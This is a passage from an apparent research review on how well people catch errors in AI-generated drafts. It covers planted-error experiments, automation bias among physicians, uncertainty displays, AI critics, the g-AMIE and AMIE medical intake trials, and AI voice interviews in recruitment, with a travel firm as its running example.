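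The catch rate varied widely with the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

One of the figures was correct but looked wrong to anybody who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. The rest would have made a harmful edit by replacing it with an incorrect figure. Harmful edits may therefore be concentrated in a few drafts that are right for reasons the reviewer does not know, such as a travel itinerary with an odd detour that avoids a closed road.

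Untrained online workers caught 82% of simple slips, while at least 13 of 20 physicians missed a misspelt medicine. The workers had a much easier job, though. They answered a direct question about one figure, with the source on the same screen, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong. The physicians had to get a whole message ready to send, and most of the messages were fine. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but they suggest that a designer would catch more errors if she had to answer specific questions on screen, such as whether every restaurant can handle a nut allergy, than if she only had to approve the trip.

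One of the three things Beck and colleagues varied was the accuracy of the first three figures, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no difference to how people judged the other seven figures, four of which were wrong. That is a little surprising, because the theory of checking effort assumes that reviewers check harder when they believe errors are common. Perhaps three examples were too few to change what people already believed about AI.

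They also offered half of the participants a bonus of 75p if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect either. The prize was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so the result is weak evidence about the scheme in which a firm pays reviewers for each planted error they correct.

The third change did affect behaviour. Some participants only had to click to reject a figure, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

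Beck and colleagues treat this as a warning about extra work, which is right for dangerous faults. A travel designer can approve a hotel with one click, but if she rejects it, she has to find another with a free room at the same price. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the faults and another correct them, though they have not tested this. In a firm whose drafts are mostly sound, however, the break-even formula implies that the drop in harmful edits could be worth more than the extra catches.

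Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Choosing reviewers for their scepticism on this evidence would be rash, because scepticism helps when four figures in seven are wrong but might do more harm than good when only one draft in fifty is faulty.

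### Experts who receive wrong advice

Online workers may behave differently from experts, so experiments that gave experts deliberately wrong advice are also useful. These experiments measure how often the experts' final answers were right, which is close to a catch rate, but the experts were not correcting a written draft.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI product suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

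| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A firm that looked only at its good drafts would see no reason to pay for a senior reviewer. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

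Training people to be critical of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got the unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. They chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

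These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did about equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with planted errors was roughly twice the average gap. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI, whereas someone at sign-off has to start from its draft.

### Lawyers, accountants and financial advisers

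Planted-error experiments with these professions are hard to find, and the nearest ones test a different skill. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) had three people with lending experience each review a fictitious loan application, without telling them that its bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms had been altered with AI. That tests whether reviewers can spot a client's doctored documents, not whether they can spot faults in their own firm's advice, and three reviewers are too few to establish a detection rate for the profession.

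In law, the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 students. According to the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early did better later, even without it, and that using AI to revise finished work carried risks. The trial is relevant to whether AI should draft or act as a second reader, but it provides no catch rate. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

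*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a good argument that reviewing a legal draft cannot uncover omissions, even in principle. It separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in the draft points to the missing case, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

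That conclusion is too strong for some services. A designer can find a forgotten nut allergy by reading the family's chat, without replanning the trip. The conclusion does hold for a better hotel that the AI never considered, or a legal case that no client could have known about. A law firm measuring its catch rate should therefore plant invented citations in some drafts, remove relevant cases from others, and report the two rates separately, since a high rate for invented citations would be almost no evidence that reviewers notice missing cases.

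### Judging first, and showing the evidence

A reviewer who has already decided what a good answer would look like can compare the draft with that. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) applies this idea in software for evaluating documents. Reviewers must finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, with the passages that support each of the AI's judgements. The developers demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors. No one seems to have tested this order of work on people who review AI drafts.

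Judging first also takes time, and a designer who plans the whole trip before opening the AI's itinerary saves none. She could instead read the family's conversation and list the few things the trip must include. That would take a few minutes and give her a way to notice omissions, but its effect on the catch rate is also unknown.

There is more evidence on showing sources beside each claim. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, worked on chatbots that analyse how people use a website. When a chatbot reports that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their baskets, the reader can point at the number and see in a panel how the software got it. In this example, the software selected mobile users in South Africa, found that 67.3% had put something in a basket and 36% went on to the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the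 first. A travel firm could do the same with "step-free entrance" by showing the supplier's record and the date of the last check.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 online participants each, who saw either these panels, the program code behind the numbers, or no explanation. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained planted errors, and people rated those claims as less accurate with the panels than with the code or no explanation. A firm would want this result, since many aids make people trust everything more. But participants only rated the claims and did not have to correct anything, so it is still uncertain how the panels would affect the share of errors reviewers catch.

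A less informative display can backfire. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers in which the AI had highlighted the facts it relied on. The highlights made them faster but also more likely to believe that an answer was correct. The difference may be that Law's panels let people retrace the calculation, whereas highlights mainly show that the answer refers to the question. A link to a hotel's home page is closer to a highlight, because it shows that the hotel exists but the designer still has to find out about the steps.

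Showing physicians the AI's reasoning has had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats for radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. However, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians misled by a model's answer did no better after seeing its reasoning. That study's estimates are extremely imprecise, with one confidence interval running from about 7 to 7,000, so it is weak evidence against the radiology result. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that explaining why the AI chose a hotel will help its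 designer reject the wrong one.

### Marking the doubtful passages

If the AI marked the parts of a draft it was least sure of, the reviewer could concentrate on those. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical job. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were wrong. They could also follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty marks, another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the last saw words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about each.

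None of the marks made people more accurate. The group without marks answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and the three groups with marks answered between 61.7% and 64.8% correctly, differences small enough to be chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. They accepted more of its right answers, but also more of its wrong ones, 57.3% compared with 51.7% without marks.

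Scoring each step of the reasoning had a different drawback. People did less checking of their own, clicking on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searching the web less. One participant in this group saw no need to verify anything because the AI had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people substituted the scores for outside evidence.

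The marks may have been poor, since they came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers deliberately kept its overconfident scores. Better models may produce better marks, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to score individual passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. Methods that ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement are worst at detecting errors that the model repeats every time. If the AI drafting a travel proposal is consistently wrong about the hotel's entrance, such a method would leave that line unmarked, and the designer would have a reason to skip it.

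A firm could produce safer marks by using rules, such as flagging every item whose supplier record is more than a day old or every restaurant without a written answer about allergies. These rules check for missing evidence, so they do not rely on the model to detect its own mistakes.

### A second AI as critic

The clearest improvement in a trial with human experts came from having other AI models rate the AI's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned in December 2025, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy score for each recommendation. The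 score was the average of ratings by three models from different families.

The physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial, so the traffic light may have made up about half of that loss, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval is also wide enough that the true gain could be too small to matter. Because the physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

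The traffic light may have worked where Villavicencio's marks failed because the doubts came from other models. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers some support for this. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Different systems missed different errors, so one could catch some of what another missed.

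All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That fits the argument about legal drafts, and it matters for a travel firm because a forgotten allergy is also an omission. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge read an answer three times and found nothing wrong with it. Someone found the error only by comparing the answer with a source passage that the judge had not seen. The researchers also let a system revise its work on the advice of judges that lacked the relevant material, and in two of three sets of texts, the revised work was worse than the original. These results are a further reason to show an AI second reader the client's conversation as well as the brief, though doing so would only partly address omissions.

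The choice of AI reviewer matters just as much. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors of varying severity planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while those built on open models caught less than 5% of them. The weakest reviewers missed most of the blatant errors too. A weak reviewer could do harm if a designer assumes that a draft is sound because the reviewer found no errors in it.

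These tests mostly measure what the AI finds, not how much useless work it creates. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) does report them, for a checker that caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes in AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. Researchers confirmed 263 and considered only 86 of those substantial. A reviewer would read about five comments per paper to find one or two that mattered, and might stop reading them carefully after a few weeks.

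Scientific papers also differ considerably from client proposals, and a critic's catch rate is only an upper limit on what it adds to sign-off, because the designer still has to believe the warning and act on it. Qazi and colleagues included that step in their trial, so their modest result is more informative for a firm than the much higher numbers for AI working alone.

### Fewer drafts for each reviewer

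Reviewers who get fewer drafts should have more time for each one. Lijo measured how much extra checking helps, using an AI reviewer and 25 faulty drafts for each level of effort. The reviewer caught none of the faults when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

This broadly supports the idea that longer review catches more, but the gains were less regular than in the search formula. If each lookup had the same 32% chance of finding a remaining fault, three lookups would have caught 69%, more than the reviewer actually caught. The reviewer appears to have used its first lookup on the line that looked most suspicious, which was the faulty one about twice as often as expected by chance, and had less to guide it after that. With so few drafts, part of the shortfall may be luck.

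Beck's participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so errors did not slow them down. Across the whole group, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. With other characteristics controlled for, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is a problem for exception review, which works best if reviewers can read for longer without rejecting more correct work. However, participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been less certain.

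A light workload does not guarantee attention. Over three months, Faas and colleagues followed tutors who had to comment on only five conversations a week. The tutors still called the work boring and tedious, and one eventually no longer wanted to read the chats. They were also unsure what to look for, and one noticed that he had criticised the assistant for opposite things in different chats. The study did not measure a catch rate, but reviewers without a shared standard will disagree about what counts as a fault, however few drafts they read.

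Some of the changes to the tutors' software helped. The tutors could share interesting conversations with one another and received comments on their own reviews, though at least one wanted those comments more often. After the changes, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still could not see whether their work improved the assistant, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can make up for that.

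### Test errors in live work

Planting errors in a firm's daily work would give reviewers some of the feedback that the tutors lacked. The software would occasionally add a fault to a draft and record it. If the designer corrected the fault, the software would immediately tell her she had caught it. If she tried to send the draft with the fault still in it, the software would stop her and show her what she had missed.

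So far the evidence comes from visual search, where planted targets mainly helped people find more targets of the same kind. Beck and colleagues propose placing test items throughout a reviewing task to see whether people notice them, but have not tried it. It is unclear whether this would raise the catch rate for itineraries or contracts. Designers might also resent the tests or learn to recognise them.

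Even if planted errors did not improve attention, they would let the firm measure its own catch rate, which is useful because published rates range from about 20% to 82%. If designers catch a third of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably within about nine points of that. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from a third to a half after a change in procedure, the firm would need to plant roughly 135 errors under the old procedure and another 135 under the new one. A small travel firm would take months to collect that many. Giving designers a separate batch of test drafts one afternoon would be faster, but they would know it was a test.

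## Trials in which AI interviews the client and a human decides

In the experiments with planted errors, the reviewer was given the client's information and only had to use it well. When an AI system interviews the client, it also determines how much the reviewer can know about the client. Most trials of this arrangement come from medicine and recruitment. They show that AI can interview people at least as thoroughly as many professionals do, but they provide much less evidence that the human who decides afterwards improves the AI's draft.

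### How g-AMIE divides the work

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted it to question patients without giving them advice. With this version, called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a physician reads the case later and decides what to tell the patient, so nobody has to follow the conversation live.

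The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, symptoms, past illnesses and personal circumstances. Before each reply, it updates a summary and uses it to choose the next question. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of exchanges. In the second phase, it asks questions to help it choose between those diagnoses, and revises the list after every answer. In the third, it shows the patient a summary, asks whether it is correct, invites questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

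Showing clients the summary is worth copying in any service. The boy's parents would notice at once if the brief left out his nut allergy, and letting them check it before the software plans the trip costs the firm almost nothing.

A separate AI, the guardrail agent, reads every message before the patient sees it. It looks for individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommended treatment, test, referral or change of habits. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times per turn to limit the patient's wait. Instructing the chatbot not to give such advice would be a weak safeguard on its own, because worried patients ask direct questions and a chatbot trained to be helpful tends to answer them. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities. A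 travel firm could use a similar check to keep its chatbot from recommending insurance policies.

The boundary is hard to draw. Three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed record of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: the patient's own account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It writes the two factual parts first, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then drafts a message to the patient.

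The physician reviews all this on one screen, which the researchers designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, but not the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors who played patients in 60 scripted cases. Each actor performed the same case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and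 19 others rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Final result rated favourably overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

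g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the case writers considered important. It covered 64.2% of them, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. That doesn't mean that g-AMIE missed a third of what mattered, since even a very good clinician would not ask about every sign on the list.

The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training in this way of working. Physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they go. Before any reviewer had approved the plan, one told a patient that she would order blood tests. Physicians also rarely interview people by typing. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, and that nobody should read it as a ranking of professions. The fairer conclusion is that a chatbot can do a structured interview well enough for an expert to work from.

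The independent physicians agreed with the reviewer's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, so the high acceptance rate is less reassuring than it looks. In 43.3% of cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. A firm would learn very little about how many approved proposals were right by counting them.

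Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is uncertain because the two figures come from different studies, and it leaves out further time spent on patients whom the reviewer asked to come back. If each of the four rejected cases needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes. Reviewers said that reading and editing these notes took significant effort.

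### Edits that left the diagnosis no better

Across all three groups, reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. But in g-AMIE's 60 cases, their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in twenty.

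The same reviewers helped more when a person had written the draft. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the physicians' 60 cases and in 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The break-even formula predicts this difference, because better drafts give a reviewer fewer faults to correct but just as many sound passages to spoil. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest a statistical explanation, which is that drafts that score very well the first time tend to score lower on a second rating, whether or not anyone edits them.

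Some of the apparent harm may come from disagreement about what a good note looks like. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A rater who values completeness would mark that down, though a busy doctor might prefer it. Reviewers also edited for different readers, such as the patient, the next doctor or billing staff, and the raters may have had another reader in mind. Nobody had trained the reviewers for the task or told them which tests and clinics were available.

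These objections are reasonable, but the result still isn't evidence that editing helps, because the ratings showed no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the treatment plans.

Reviewers' edits tended to improve the recommended follow-up but worsen the recommended tests, where g-AMIE was already strong. From their reading of the edits, the researchers also concluded that reviewers could consistently correct details g-AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. A travel firm might therefore ask its designer to check facts and add what she knows about a place, but otherwise leave a sound itinerary alone unless she can give a reason for the change. Human editing has also lowered the quality of AI drafts in some office work.

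A firm would want to know what would have happened to patients if g-AMIE's drafts had gone out unread, but the trial did not measure this because every message went through a physician. The ratings before and after editing come close to an AI-only baseline for the diagnosis. They cannot show how often a reviewer prevented a rare and serious mistake, and sixty cases would be too few to show that anyway.

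### One hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients, because actors know their script and have nothing at stake. The patients were adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary.

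The arrangement differs from g-AMIE's in two ways. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, worded as topics to raise at the appointment, without a clinician signing off first. The clinician then met or called the patient, asked her own questions and wrote her own plan. Neither the clinician nor the patient saw AMIE's treatment plan. The study therefore tests AI intake before an ordinary consultation and provides little evidence about reviewing drafts. It was also a trial, unlike running services such as the AI intake at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles.

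A physician watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, which is encouraging, but in a sample this small the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems, and patients knew somebody was watching.

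The supervising physicians did step in with remarks three times: once to ask more about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. The first two are close to what a travel firm would want from live takeover. But having a doctor sit through every conversation would cancel out any time saved.

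Eight weeks later, three doctors used the patients' records to establish what had been wrong with them. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment. The first diagnosis on the list was right for 55. Raters who did not know whether they were judging AMIE's work or the clinicians' found the diagnoses similar in quality and saw no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans. But they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

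The clinicians had much more information than AMIE, because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most of them also had AMIE's transcript. Still, one would expect a local expert to help with practicality and cost. A chatbot may propose a good test that the clinic cannot easily arrange, just as it may propose a good hotel with six steps at the door for a client who cannot climb them.

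### Transcripts that nobody opened

Clinicians returned surveys on 60 of the visits, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. The true share may be higher, since clinicians who ignored the material had less reason to fill in a survey about it. Part of the reason was that AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so the research staff had to email each transcript. Some clinicians found it inefficient to read about a patient separately from preparing for the visit.

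Clinicians read the material in the other 44 visits. They found it helpful in 75% of these, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they described spending less of the appointment collecting information and more of it checking information and discussing what to do. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off.

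AMIE's confidence was no guide to when it needed help. The researchers looked at the list of diagnoses that AMIE kept during each conversation and found that it became more certain as the conversation went on, whether or not it was right. Further questions improved the list in cases where AMIE ended up with the right diagnosis, and there it had usually been on the right track from the first exchange, but they did not help in cases where it ended up wrong. This is a problem for a firm that wants to use exception review and flag only the clients about whom the chatbot is unsure. It also means that a longer interview won't necessarily correct a wrong initial idea.

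Two of AMIE's chats offer limited evidence that a conversation can reveal needs a booking form would miss. Both chats had to end early because the patients' real concerns, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, fell outside the study. In both cases the clinic's records listed a different reason for the visit. A family that books "two weeks in Italy" may similarly have a reason for travelling that a drop-down menu would not show.

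### Seventy thousand job applications

The largest trial of AI intake took place in recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports on a trial at PSG Global Solutions, which hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

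The voice agent and the recruiters used the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics such as commuting, shift work, experience and career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the interviewer.

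The AI conducted better interviews than the company's recruiters, and the people it interviewed stayed longer. Most of the recruiters had expected its interviews to be worse, and nearly half had expected the people it interviewed to leave sooner.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
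| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed after a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of the others. This suggests that recruiters had not simply become more lenient, because the additional hires would then probably have dropped out more often.

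A month is a short time, even in an industry where people leave quickly. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, points out, however, that the productivity records don't cover everyone who was hired.

The improvement most likely came from the voice agent covering more of the interview guide. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those by human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel argue that differences in how recruiters conduct interviews add noise to the information a company collects, and that an AI reduces this noise while still responding to each applicant. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the gap in topics arose because recruiters more often ended an interview early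 when the applicant failed a basic requirement, which saves time.

A travel firm with a dozen designers probably has the same problem, with one always asking about mobility and another about food. A chatbot that asks every family about both would give the firm more consistent briefs, even if its conversation is less charming than the best designer's.

### What the reviewers did with the interviews

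Recruiters gave slightly higher marks to applicants interviewed by AI than to those they had interviewed themselves (2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale), entirely because they gave more middle marks and fewer low ones. But when they decided whether to hire the applicants interviewed by AI, they relied less on the interview marks and more on the language test. They seem to have treated an interview they had not conducted as weaker evidence, which is sensible if independent evidence is available. A travel designer often has nothing comparable to the language test, apart from records of the family's earlier trips.

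Decisions also took longer. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.69 days in the AI group and 2.58 days in the human group. The voice agent was available day and night, but its interviews took place only a few hours sooner. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with AI and 19 with a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

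These figures measure waiting time, and the paper does not report how many minutes recruiters spent on each review. A recruiter who has just finished an interview can decide while it is fresh, but one who receives a recording from the AI has to find time to review it, and recordings can arrive faster than she can review them. A travel firm that lets a chatbot interview clients all weekend may therefore find 40 briefs waiting on Monday morning, and some of the hotels will have sold out by the time a designer reaches the last brief.

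The voice agent failed for technical reasons in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. The main results already include these interviews, because Jabarian and Henkel counted everyone assigned to the AI, whether or not the interview worked. A service with fewer customers would still want a person to call back anyone whose AI interview ended in either way.

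Whether AI interviews save money depends heavily on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, a company there would need 8,475 interviews to recover the set-up cost, and at the highest it never would. If a human interview cost $6.37, the company would need only 1,972 interviews at the lowest AI price. These are rough estimates, and they leave out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct.

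These results do not carry over to every setting. In *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits roles with many applicants and a structured interview. An employer hiring for a call centre knows in advance what to ask, whereas a family planning a holiday with a grandmother and a seven-year-old will raise subjects that nobody put in the interview guide. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with PSG Global Solutions after the experiment ended.

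### Letting people choose their interviewer

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They scored lower on both the language and the reasoning test than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up in which Jabarian and Reshidi used the same experiment to model what happens when employers notice this pattern. Employers that take the choice into account hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

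A travel firm has no reason to penalise clients who choose a chatbot, but it should expect them to differ from clients who choose a person. If clients with complicated trips ask for a person, the designers will appear to make more mistakes than the AI. The firm would have to assign some willing clients at random to a chatbot or a person to find out which kind of intake produces better proposals.

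### Does the interview tell the expert anything new?

Jabarian and Henkel replaced a human interviewer with an AI. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether recruiters choose better when they have a report from an AI interview than when they see only a CV. Its two experiments took place on micro1, a recruitment platform that makes the interviewing software and employs two of the researchers.

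In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters saw the AI's report on their candidates, and others saw only the CV and an automatic score for how well it matched the job. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

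The report helped mainly by testing the claims on candidates' CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who finished the AI interview had listed a required skill on their CV but showed no knowledge of it. An independent software developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had a skill. The platform's historical records suggest that such reports help most with junior candidates, whose CVs contain the least information.

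Recruiters on this platform mostly don't open the link to the recording and transcript. That did little harm here because the AI's ratings were accurate enough. But it shows that human review can in practice mean reading only a summary, even when the full conversation is one click away.

### Wishes that conflict

Patients and applicants in these trials already knew the answers to most of the questions, such as where it hurt or whether they could work nights. A travel intake also has to establish what a family would give up, such as whether they would accept a longer train journey to afford a hotel with a pool. The tests of planning software with simulated clients suggested that people often don't know this until they see the options.

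Neither the AMIE trials nor the recruitment trials measured how well an AI brings out such conflicts. Research interviews are closer to the task because their purpose is to find out what people want. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares 139 interviews by AI, 154 with a fixed set of questions and only 24 by expert human moderators, who were too expensive to use for a larger group. With so few human interviews, the study could easily miss even a substantial difference between AI and human moderators, up to about 0.6 standard deviations. An AI interview cost about $33 per person, including $10 for the participant.

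g-AMIE's second phase suggests what a chatbot could do once it has shown the family a few rough trips, though nobody has tested it for travel. It would ask the questions that decide between them, such as whether a pool matters more than shorter journeys. For a pension or a will, where clients find it harder to imagine the consequences, an adviser should probably have this part of the conversation herself.

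### What a later reviewer cannot recover

The most obvious loss when AI interviews clients is that some give up. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, a company received 34,493 applications for one junior software job and invited about three quarters of the applicants to an AI interview. Only 25% of those invited completed it. Recruiters could shortlist invited applicants who didn't complete it, but in practice they ignored them. Of the finalists from the AI group, 54% passed the last interview, compared with 34% of those chosen from CVs alone, but there were only 70 finalists in total, so the difference could be due to chance.

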